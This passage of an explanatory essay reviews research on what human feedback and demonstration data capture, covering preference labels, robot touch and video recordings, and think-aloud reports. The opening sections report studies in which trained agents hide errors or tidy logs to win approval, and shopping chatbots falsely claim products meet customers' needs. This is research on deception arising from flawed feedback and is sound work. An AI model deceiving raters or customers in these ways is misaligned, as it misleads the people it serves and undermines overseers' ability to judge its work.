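They prove that if the log depends only on what happened, and standard training produces a policy that isn't the best one, that policy has at least one of these two faults. They simulated two installation tasks, each in two settings. The standard method led to the wrong action in all four cases. A version given the rater's exact beliefs led to the right action in three. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had switched off the error messages, so the labels couldn't show how much the rater would have minded that.

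These simulations used tiny tasks and a synthetic rater that chose according to a formula. Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs that precisely. A simpler remedy in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is to train the reward model on only what the rater saw. The standard reward model is trained on the full record, including the hidden error, along with the rater's approval, so it can learn that hidden errors are good. Removing what the rater didn't see prevents this, but a developer can do so only if the dataset stores the rater's view. Even then, a log that the agent has tidied up will still look good.

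In a small test reported in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read the text of 29 matched pairs of sessions and tried to tell whether the model had followed instructions about how to do the task. A majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses, and the volunteers agreed only slightly more than chance. The author deliberately made the task difficult, so people might do better in ordinary work. Still, a developer who wants labels on how an agent worked should probably show raters more than its final message.

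### Judging before the outcome

Raters can see everything a model did without knowing the results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots. The chatbots could see a table of products, but the customer had to ask about them. A typical customer needed a television with 8K resolution. If none of the three on offer had it, a chatbot could please the customer by claiming that one did.

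The researchers used a language model as the rater and collected about 10,000 comparisons from it for training. They did this in two ways. In the first, the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In the second, a language model simulated the purchase first, so the rater could see whether the product met the requirement. With immediate ratings, the chatbot's satisfaction scores rose during training while customers' results got worse.

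Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try the two chatbots. Participants rated the service right after deciding what to buy, and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. The researchers scored the customer's real benefit as −1 for a purchase that missed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

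| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the worrying one for anyone who buys preference labels, because immediate ratings barely distinguish a chatbot that left customers worse off from one that helped them. The simulation doesn't need to be very accurate to help, because its outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. But shopping for a single stated feature is an easy case, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Probably no one would have thought to simulate Maria's accountant puzzling over a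 delivery note three weeks later.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes instead of simulating them. They asked people whether short posts came from Reddit users or an AI system, and gave them a list of clues written by a model. Without clues, people were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers trained one version of the clue-writer on 18,891 human choices about which explanation was better. They trained another using predictions of whether a reader would get the right answer, which were learned from about 21,000 real decisions.

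In a randomised test with 1,277 people, readers of the decision-trained clues were right 63.8% of the time. Readers of clues from the other five methods, including the one trained on preferences, were right between 51.2% and 55.2% of the time. On a second task, guessing an American politician's party from a speech, the decision-trained clues again beat ordinary prompting by about 10 points. People evidently couldn't tell which explanations would help them, or at least didn't choose them for that reason.

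Shu and colleagues also tried replacing the human decisions with a language model's, and that version reached 55.2%. The model playing a reader got 76.4% of its answers right, while real readers given the same kind of clues got 51.3%, so it was a poor guide to what would help them. Liang and colleagues' simulated customers were good enough, judging by the test with real people. A developer using simulated raters would need to run a similar test for each new task.

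### Which repairs have helped?

Several other experiments add information to the label. Wang and colleagues tested adding preference strengths and written reasons on the Nvidia data. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, added criteria, likely context and profiles of the person choosing. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added short reason tags to comparisons of simulated robots. The simplest way to check whether such additions help is held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward model agrees with labels it didn't see in training. A better but rarer test is whether the model trained from those labels behaves better.

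| Added to the label | Held-out accuracy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | 91.5% → 92.7% | 52.8 → 52.9 on a chatbot benchmark |
| Written reasons | 90.0% → 88.1% | – |
| Reason tags | – | Reached the goal in 66.7% → 73.3% of runs |
| Stated criteria, synthetic labels | 51.1% → 98.5% | – |
| Likely context, real labels | 77.2% → 78.1% | – |
| Profile inferred from 32 labels, synthetic people | 52.8% → 76.2% | – |

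To account for how strongly raters preferred one response, Wang and colleagues made a "much better" label count three times as much in training as a "slightly better" one. This improved the reward model a little. When they trained a chatbot directly on the labels, the differences were within the margin of error. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the same weighting, which is reasonable because raters can record the strength of a preference with one click.

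When the researchers trained a model to write out a rater's justification before giving its verdict, it chose correctly less often than a model trained to give the verdict alone. They suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out for itself than by copying people's explanations. This is weak evidence against collecting reasons, because the training set had only about 6,600 tasks and the raters wrote in whatever form they liked. A justification may also omit the reason that mattered, as the surgeons' lessons omitted steps. Even so, anyone paying raters to write justifications should test whether they help.

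Tagging preferences with reasons helped in one experiment, but no more than a simple penalty on the rewards did. In 350 comparisons of a robot driving around obstacles, a person chose the better path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The policy trained with these tags reached its goal more often, and its paths won 65.4% of blind comparisons, up from 33.1%. Training with a penalty for large or jumpy rewards, and no tags, led to 75.0% of runs succeeding and 68.3% of the comparisons won. With so little data, the tags may mostly have made an unreliable reward model more stable. The comparisons also came from only three judges.

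Reasons written by models seem to do better. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) found that they made preference learning more effective, and *RationalRewards* (2026) used them to build a reward model for images that beat every open model that gives only a score. But these are reconstructed reasons. They can point out a visible flaw in an image, whereas a rater's knowledge of the client it was for would have to come from the rater. (Reasons attached to an agent's actions raise further questions, since the agent has to act on them.)

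Giving a reward model the context clearly helps when the context determines which answer is better. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to create pairs of answers whose ranking reverses when the context changes. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and its two contexts are a nutrition class and a business competition. A reward model can do no better than chance on these pairs without the context, but a model trained for the task was almost always right when given a one-sentence criterion.

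The gain in accuracy on real labels was under one percentage point. The labels came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Visitors hadn't said what they wanted the answers for, so GPT-4 had to infer it. When GPT-4 was also given the visitor's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but the context it wrote could then reveal that choice. Contexts written by the visitors might have produced a result anywhere between the two. Pitis and colleagues also found that reward models sometimes fail to use context. Several still scored good answers higher when instructed to prefer bad ones.

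Of these, the profile experiment comes closest to testing the value of recording who the rater was. GPT-4 Turbo labelled answers in the character of five invented people, then inferred a profile of each from a sample of the labels. Profiles inferred from two labels raised accuracy from 52.8% to 63.7%, and 32 labels brought it close to the 80.3% that the true profiles gave. Real people are surely less consistent than characters played by a model. But grouping a person's labels requires an ID, even if it is anonymous, so the result is a good argument for storing one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead uses each chatbot user's record of choices to estimate how attentive that user is, because companies that collect comparisons from the public can't check each user's work.

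People can also edit an answer instead of choosing between two. If Maria changes "We will refund you" to "We have taken two doors off your bill", her edit shows what was wrong and what she wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to learn from such edits. A developer can treat the edited version as a demonstration, or use the edit as a preference label that ranks the new version above the old. The second is safer when people fix only the worst part of an answer.

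Edits have a bias of their own, because the draft influences the person. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an article about hot dogs summarized for young children. The model has wrongly inferred that the user likes questions and answers, so it drafts the summary in that format. The user makes the language suitable for children but keeps the format, which they wouldn't have used if they had written the summary from scratch. A dataset that keeps only the final text would record the format as the user's choice. Keeping the draft as well would show that it came from the model.

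## What do recordings of physical skill miss?

Manual work depends on things that no screen or camera shows, unlike Maria's clicks or a rater's choice between two answers, which happen on a screen. Suppose Tom, a joiner who fits doors for Maria's firm, wears a head camera while he screws on a hinge. The video shows his hand turning a screwdriver and then stopping, but not that he stopped because the screw had gone stiff.

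Much of what Tom knows is what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge, so measuring the right quantities while he works would help more than interviewing him.

### One movement, many forces

Cameras and joint sensors record positions, but the force behind a position also depends on the material. For anything springy,

force = stiffness × distance pressed in

Two presses can look almost the same on video but take very different amounts of force. Pressing 2 millimetres into soft foam with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre takes 2 newtons, about the weight of two small apples, while pressing as far into firm rubber with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre takes 20. A hand position estimated from video can easily be off by more than those 2 millimetres. The force needed varies this much with ordinary objects too. In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how hard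 a robot had to push to plug a charger into two real sockets, and the readings ranged from about 5 to 37 newtons.

Fingertips also detect slipping, texture and the shape of whatever they touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, cites an estimate that the hand has 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes two films of the same woman taking a match from a box and lighting it. She needs seven seconds in the first film and four times as long in the second, when her fingertips are anaesthetised, although she can still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

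Tom probably also hears the screwdriver start to slip, looks at the gap above the door before he swings it, and braces the door with his foot. A head camera roughly follows where he faces but doesn't track where his eyes settle, and it may not show his feet.

Tom makes some movements only to find something out, such as rocking the door a few millimetres to feel where it catches. A model trained on the video might ignore the rocking as a mistake, or copy it without learning anything from it, because the data doesn't include what Tom felt. Movements made to see better are easier to record. *ActiveScale* (2026) points out that the path of a head camera shows people shifting their viewpoint to find an object or look past an obstruction. A camera fixed to the wall would miss this.

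### What each device keeps

Robot developers record manual tasks in four main ways. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, often by moving a matching arm or a pair of virtual-reality controllers. A person can also take over from a robot that is already working. The other three methods don't need a robot present.

| Method | What the recording keeps | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|
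| Teleoperation | The robot's camera images, joint positions and commands, plus touch if the robot has sensors | How the person would have done the task by hand |
| Hand-held gripper | The gripper's path and a close-up camera view, plus touch or sound if someone fits a sensor | Skilled use of separate fingers, and contact away from the sensor |
| Worn camera | Video from the worker's viewpoint, from which software estimates head and hand positions | Force, touch and commands that a robot could carry out |
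| Sensor glove | Finger angles and fingertip pressure, often with a camera and a wrist tracker | Contact on the palm, and commands that a robot could carry out |

Even methods that record touch capture only a little of it. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a glove with four pressure sensors on each fingertip, giving 20 readings for the whole hand. Hand-held grippers can carry finer sensors. According to Voxel51, the FreeTacMan dataset combines a wrist camera with two sensors that film a soft pad from behind as it deforms. The gripper in *ManiWAV* (2024) has a microphone.

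A person holding a gripper still feels more than these sensors record. Xiang and colleagues had their demonstrators work from the gripper's camera picture and their sense of touch, to give them roughly the same information as the robot. But the demonstrators could feel a knock anywhere on the gripper, while the sensors covered only a patch on each fingertip. On two of the six tasks, picking up a thin card and taking one utensil from a crowded bin, the sensors were too bulky to use, so the researchers recorded no touch data.

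### The teleoperator's numb fingers

In teleoperation, the robot may have good touch sensors while the person controlling it feels very little. The person then performs worse than they would by hand, and the policy copies that performance. *The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) compares these operators to people with anaesthetised fingertips, who grip too hard, drop things and rely on their eyes.

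In an experiment, operators had to roll a peg under a robot finger without seeing it. They always felt the overall force through the controls. In one condition, a display with 32 small inflatable dots also pressed the pattern of contact onto their fingertip. Without the dots, the robot finger slipped off the peg more often and the operators needed more strokes.

Kota and colleagues then trained one policy on demonstrations made with the dots and another on demonstrations made without them. The first needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, and the second needed 19. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance, but the first policy was also 29% faster on average and moved much more like a bare human finger. Both policies received images from the robot's touch sensor, so the difference came from what the operators had felt.

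*HapticWorld* (2026) compared demonstrations that people gave with and without force feedback, in a simulator learned from real recordings. It reports that policies trained on 50 demonstrations with feedback wiped a real whiteboard in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 for policies trained on demonstrations without it. The difference was smaller for opening a microwave, where successes fell from 19 to 14 without feedback. Some of the gap may come from the simulator, because people who couldn't feel the contact used forces outside the range it had learned from.

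For *PACE* (2026), the same operator used the same device to insert keys and plugs. Without force feedback, fewer than 30% of demonstrations succeeded for a key, a three-pin plug, a USB connector and an Ethernet connector, and the researchers couldn't practically collect enough successes to train on. A developer who buys only successful demonstrations may not know how many failed attempts the operator discarded.

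Operators' success rates can also fail to reveal problems in their demonstrations. In a simulated lifting task in *ACE-F* (2025), operators did about equally well with and without force feedback, but the policy trained on the demonstrations with feedback did significantly better. The operators with feedback had probably felt the gripper bump the table and used that to judge when to close the gripper.

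Even simple feedback can help operators. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) describes showing them force and touch readings on a display. With the display, successful demonstrations of a gear assembly task rose from 85 to 93 in 100, and the session took 65 minutes instead of 75.

The type of feedback matters, though. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) tested visual and touch warnings given to demonstrators when the robot couldn't follow their movements. On a peg insertion task, touch warnings alone made the demonstrations more variable, and the resulting policy did worse than one based on visual warnings. Touch warnings beat visual ones on a circle-tracing task, and combining the two worked best on both tasks. The touch warnings signaled the robot's limits and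 did not reproduce the feel of the peg, so these results are weak evidence against restoring touch.

### Learning with and without touch

The clearest way to find out what a signal contributes is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained on the same demonstrations with and without touch. Xiang and colleagues compared π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, with a version built to use touch. All the policies in the table had a wrist camera.

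| Task | Demonstrations | Success without touch | Success with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag (Yang and colleagues) | 203 | 50% | 72% |
| Put a straw through a lid (Yang and colleagues) | 209 | 43% | 65% |
| Wipe a whiteboard (Yang and colleagues) | 207 | 47% | 65% |
| Insert a plug (Yang and colleagues) | 202 | 33% | 50% |
| Place a rigid block (Yang and colleagues) | 208, including some with a sponge | 60% | 60% |
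| Turn a doorknob and open the door (Xiang and colleagues) | 100 | 100% | 97% |
| Thread a nut onto a screw (Xiang and colleagues) | 100 | 47% | 47% |
| Plug in a charger (Xiang and colleagues) | 100 | 20% | 13% |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key (Xiang and colleagues) | 100 | 57% | 10% |

Touch helped most when the robot couldn't see its own fingers well. When Yang and colleagues removed the wrist camera but kept the more distant cameras, touch raised success at the bag task from 22% to 82%, and at wiping from 22% to 72%. Adding the wrist camera when touch was already available brought no consistent gain, so the two apparently provide some of the same information. Yang and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the smaller differences in their half of the table may not be reliable.

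The results from Xiang and colleagues are less favorable to touch sensors, but their comparison is less controlled. The touch version of π0.5 had also been trained further on data from other robots and sensors, so something besides touch may explain its trouble with the Allen key. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the sensors covered too little of the contact and that the models struggled to turn the readings into suitable actions. The nut task supports the second explanation. Both models succeeded equally often, but the one with touch pushed with more than 40 newtons in 83% of its runs, compared with 27% for the other.

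Touch also mattered less in their tests because they used the same kind of socket and the same doorknob as in the demonstrations. When they changed features that a camera can't easily see, such as the force a task required, the policies that used touch adapted better. Leaving out a signal does more harm when the signal varies, as with the £500 rule in Maria's firm.

The benefit of a touch signal also depends on how it is processed. *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a sensor that films dots on a soft pad. On a peg insertion task, the model succeeded in 20 of 30 trials with or without the sensor's raw images. It succeeded in 22 when given the movements of the dots, calculated from the same images, and in 23 when given the raw images, the dot movements and the shape of the dent together. Across three tasks, the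 full combination raised successes from 52 to 71 of 90 trials. If collectors keep the raw recordings, later researchers may be able to extract more from them.

In *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), adding touch raised average success over four tasks from 39.6% to 54.2%. Success ranged from 47.9% to 67.4% across different ways of processing the touch images. *TacO* (2026) compared four kinds of touch sensor on three tasks and found that the benefit also depended on the sensor, its material and the task. In *Evo-DexBench* (2026), touch helped on most of 30 tasks, particularly those that involved rotating objects or moving hinged parts.

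Li and colleagues got the largest improvement by training the model to predict future touch. They gave it 1,000 glove demonstrations and 150 robot demonstrations for each of five tasks, which included screwing in a light bulb and turning exactly one page of a book. The average score was 26% with vision alone. Adding touch as an input raised it to 42%, and adding the prediction training raised it to 70%. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, and each comes from only ten trials per task.

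### Sound and gaze

Sound is cheap to record, but its value depends on whether the contact makes a distinctive noise. *MicCheck* (2025) attached a small clip-on microphone to a robot and trained each policy on 20 demonstrations. The robot unplugged a connector in all ten trials. When sorting objects by whether they made a sound, it got seven out of ten right for one kind and six out of ten for the other, only a little better than chance. *Audio-VLA* (2025) reports that contact sounds helped a robot detect changes in friction while wiping and changes in weight while scooping. Its policies did worse with vision alone, but they needed specific training on robot sounds to make good use of the audio.

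Gaze can show which part of a scene mattered to a person, even if they would never think to mention it. It seems to work better for guiding a policy's attention than for deciding what to remove from the image. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) used gaze as a training signal, which raised average success over four object positions from 74% to 83% in an experiment with missing camera views. Blurring everything away from the gaze point lowered success on a related test from 85.9% to 78.5%, probably because the policy still needed to see the table and the surrounding objects.

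Virtual-reality headsets often include eye tracking, so teleoperation projects can record gaze with little extra equipment, as *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) did. But *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that the recording device changes where people look, and that this affects how well policies learn from their gaze. If Tom controlled a robot through a headset, he might stare at the screwdriver tip because he could no longer feel it.

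### What more video has achieved

Worn cameras don't record most of these signals, but they are so much cheaper to use that the datasets made with them have become very large. Claru's catalogue entry for the public dataset *Egocentric-100K* gives its size as 100,405 hours of factory and other manual work. The sample record from the dataset's publisher, builddotai, lists the factory, the worker and the properties of the video, but has no field for force, touch or gaze. The video is 456 pixels wide, a low resolution for seeing a fingertip slip.

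Datasets that record more kinds of signal are usually smaller. *IndEgo* (Chavan, Imgrund and colleagues, 2025) contains about 197 hours of industrial work recorded from the workers' viewpoint. This may be changing, since Human Archive, a company that sells recordings with touch as well as video, says it collects more than 2,000 hours a week.

Video at this scale does help robots. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on up to 20,854 hours of video from places such as homes, shops and workshops, using software to estimate the hand movements. They then trained it further on robot demonstrations, usually 100 for each of five tasks: rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, using tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. As the video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling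 off. The robot's perception system consisted of three cameras, one on its head and one on each wrist. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a similar rise on four other tasks as the video increased to 7,831 hours, with the amount of robot data held fixed.

The company Dyna went much further with its Dyna-2 model. According to *ZEGO* (2026), increasing the human video from 1,000 to 1 million hours raised the model's average score on 14 physical tasks from 20% to 53%, with the later robot training unchanged. Dyna reported in a press release, carried by the Winchester Sun, that success in "high-precision manufacturing tasks" rose from 20% to between 80% and 90%. But topicqueue found in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that this figure is for a single task.

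More human video improves models' predictions of some parts of a robot's movement more than others. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) increased its human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting where the wrist would go fell by 10% to 20%, but errors in predicting how the wrist would turn and where the fingertips would be showed no consistent fall. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because human and robot hands differ too much and software estimates human finger positions too poorly from video. Success in a simulated kitchen rose by only about six percentage points.

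Robots also need data of their own. In experiments by Li and colleagues, policies trained only on human demonstrations scored zero, even though those demonstrations included touch. *T-Rex* (2026) started with 22,889 hours of human video, found that this gave its model a limited understanding of contact, and added 100 hours of teleoperation with touch.

### When can a camera stand in for touch?

Brooks argues that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" for dexterity, and he names Figure and Tesla as companies betting that it is. His best argument is that machines learned to recognise speech partly because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand it. Nobody has done this for touch, and there is no established way to record it, store it and play it back. Brooks runs a wheeled-robot company that competes with humanoid makers for investment,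 but the argument doesn't depend on his commercial interest.

Cameras can capture some information about touch because contact often leaves visible traces. A sponge flattens, a cable bends, and a peg stops moving when it hits the edge of the hole. *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) describes a model that predicts touch readings from camera images and the robot's position, and these predictions often helped the robot. *Dex-X* (2026) simulated the contacts seen in human videos to produce touch data without a glove. The resulting policy picked up a real cube in 28 of 30 trials with touch input, but only 11 without touch input, so the robot itself still needed touch sensors.

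*Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much of touch a camera can replace. The researchers first trained a policy that had touch, then trained a second policy to act the same way using vision alone. On four real tasks, the second policy succeeded 22.5 percentage points more often than an ordinary vision-only policy, and came within 3.75 points of the one with touch. The images evidently contained most of the information that touch had supplied, but training the second policy still required demonstrations with touch.

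Touch seems to add little or nothing to cameras for placing rigid objects and turning ordinary doorknobs. More video also helps with some tasks that look as if they need touch, such as unscrewing the bottle caps in *EgoScale*, although Dyna's average success rate was only 53%. The case for touch sensors is stronger when the contact is out of sight, as in the opaque bag, or when the robot has to keep the right pressure throughout the task, as in wiping. In *ForceFlow* (2026), a robot that lost its vision at the moment of contact could still use force alone to wipe a whiteboard in 90% of trials and use a stamp in 80%. It failed every time at plugging, inserting and cleaning a vase, because it also had to see where it was going.

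Whether touch helps is hardest to judge for insertion tasks. It helped in Yang and colleagues' experiments with a plug, helped slightly in Qin and colleagues' with a peg, and didn't help in Xiang and colleagues' with a charger. How tightly the parts fit, how much the camera can see and how the model processes touch probably all matter, but these experiments varied too many of these factors at once to separate their effects.

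More video cannot help a robot distinguish objects that look the same. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to sort balls that looked alike but were made of different materials. The vision-only policy scored 20%, and the policy with touch scored 56%. Placing every ball in some cup, even the wrong one, would have scored 60%, so the glove had recorded a signal that the robot could not yet use reliably.

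## Is what people say while working a true record of how they work?

A microphone could record some of what cameras and touch sensors miss. Tom might mutter "gone stiff" as the screw tightens, and Maria might say "two cracked, so ten" as she types. Talk like this is easy to record, but training a model on it relies on two assumptions.

What people say while working is a true record of how they work only if two assumptions hold. The first is that talking doesn't change the work. If Maria checks her sums twice because a microphone is on, the recording shows how she works when somebody is listening. The second is that her words are true and reasonably complete. She might work exactly as usual but leave out the thought that mattered, or give a reason that had nothing to do with what she did. Researchers know more about the first assumption because they can compare people who talk with people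 who stay silent, but they can't check a transcript against what a person was really thinking.

### Voicing a thought and explaining it

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out the standard theory of thinking aloud. A person working on a problem holds a few items in short-term memory, and saying them out loud takes little extra thought. In an example from *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998), someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". This would mean little to a listener, but it follows the arithmetic closely, since six times 24 is 144 and thirty times 24 is 720. The person had to have those numbers in mind anyway, so saying them shouldn't change the calculation, though it may slow it down a little.

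Asking the person why they split the sum that way is different, because they have to work out an explanation they didn't need for the multiplication. Ericsson and Simon expect this to change how the person thinks. People who have to explain themselves tend to adopt more orderly methods that are easier to describe, and so they mostly perform better. A developer might welcome the improvement, but the dataset then contains a method the person doesn't normally use.

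The theory also explains why people can't report steps they have automated, or how they recognise a face. The intermediate results don't pass through short-term memory, so people can't voice them.

That fits the surgeons who left out half of a procedure while teaching it. But Ericsson and Simon deny that all of an expert's thinking becomes automatic. Chess masters who think aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position voice plans, evaluations and reasoning. Both observations could be right, since a difficult chess position forces even a master to think, while an experienced surgeon may do the routine parts of an operation without much thought. Collectors will therefore probably learn more from an expert's unusual cases than from more ordinary ones.

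### Does talking change the work?

Thinking aloud seems to slow people down, on average, without making them much better or worse at the task. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. It found a correlation of −0.03 between thinking aloud and performance, which was indistinguishable from zero. The correlation stayed close to zero after allowing for whether the task was mainly visual. But instructions to describe or explain thoughts and actions raised performance, as the theory predicts. Both kinds of instruction tended to make people slower.

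One of the theory's two authors also co-wrote this test of it, but so many studies support the main result that it is hard to dismiss. A more serious problem is that an average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found such effects when they compared students who thought aloud with students who worked silently on four tasks.

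| Task | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time taken for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two gambles | +20 percentage points | +22% |
| Add three three-digit numbers mentally | −14 percentage points | +7% |
| Solve an anagram | No significant change | +44% |
| Complete a visual pattern | No significant change | +7% |

Accuracy did not change significantly across the four tasks combined. The students who added numbers had to remember partial sums, and talking probably competed for the same limited memory. The gambles were more tedious than difficult. A student might have to choose between a 32% chance of $6.90, worth $2.21 on average, and a 54% chance of $4.30, worth $2.32. People working silently often guess at calculations like these, and Russo and colleagues suspect that the talkers took more care because someone could hear their mistakes. A contractor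 who talks into a microphone while working might also take more care.

Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so the effect sizes are uncertain. But the pattern doesn't fit well with Ericsson and Simon's theory, which can explain why talking would interfere with addition, because of the load on memory, but not why it would affect the gambles. The theory also suggests that talking might hurt performance on the visual patterns, because people would have to turn pictures into words, but it didn't. Russo and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet predict which tasks talking will change, so researchers should test each one against a silent group.

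*Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task* (Ali and Peebles, 2013) reports another exception. Ali and Peebles asked 60 students to interpret six line graphs and deliberately did not ask for explanations. Students who studied each graph silently and then described it understood more graphs correctly than students who thought aloud. Two other groups also talked while they worked, and their scores were closer to those of the first think-aloud group than to the silent group's. In one of these two groups, each student was alone in the room, so the presence of an experimenter is an unlikely cause. With 15 students in each group, though, only the difference between the silent group and the first think-aloud group was statistically significant.

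Talking can also harm a skill that doesn't depend on words. In a 1990 experiment that Ali and Peebles describe, people who had described a face were later worse at recognising it than people who hadn't. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing, and suggested that the features people can describe crowd out the ones they can't. Ericsson (2002) replied that people in such experiments must give a particular kind of description, whereas thinking aloud lets them say whatever comes to mind. That is a fair defence of thinking aloud, but data companies often ask workers for descriptions.

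More recent studies mostly agree with the meta-analysis. *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they judged what some measurements showed, and found no significant difference between talkers and silent workers in where they looked or how they justified their conclusions in writing. The largest direct comparison, *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025), recruited 640 people to think aloud and 60 to work silently. They all played the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4.

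People who talked while working solved 49% of the problems, and the silent group solved 53% of the same problems, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The talkers took 125 seconds on average, compared with 118 for the silent group. Both groups found the same problems hard, which suggests that talking did not lead people to use a very different method. Most developers could accept a loss of four percentage points in exchange for a record of how people reached their answers.

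### Do people know why they acted?

Even if talking doesn't change how people work, they may be wrong about why they do what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case for this. In one study it reports, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

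In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then had to name a detergent. Seeing the pairs raised the rate of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for instance, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked about their reasons look for a plausible cause, as they would if they were explaining a stranger's behaviour, rather than remembering how they decided, and that they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had picked it, and many gave reasons.

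Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but add that they were bad at predicting which factors would have an effect. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that the experiments themselves may have prompted some of the answers. Ericsson and Simon accept many of the findings but object to the questions. If shoppers never noticed the position of the stockings, they have no memory of it and must guess when asked what caused their choice. A transcript recorded during the choice would also have missed the position effect, but nobody would have had to invent a cause.

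More recent evidence suggests that people have better self-knowledge than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, that differed in nine ways. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. For homes, the average correlation between the two was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films, it was 0.57. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

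The participants might have inferred the weights by looking back over their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. So people seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't infer even from a full record of them.

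They were less accurate in describing how they combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly described their overall method, such as using only the most important feature, compared with 17% by chance. The conditions also favoured accurate descriptions. Every feature was on the screen, about half of the people choosing homes relied on a single one, and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

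These results are largely compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. People seem able to report the considerations they deliberately weighed, but not influences they never noticed. Maria's account of the phone call and the £500 limit would probably be accurate. If she also tends to be more generous to whichever customer is at the top of her list, she is unlikely to know it, and a data company would have to find the pattern in her invoices.

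### What large collections of speech can and can't show

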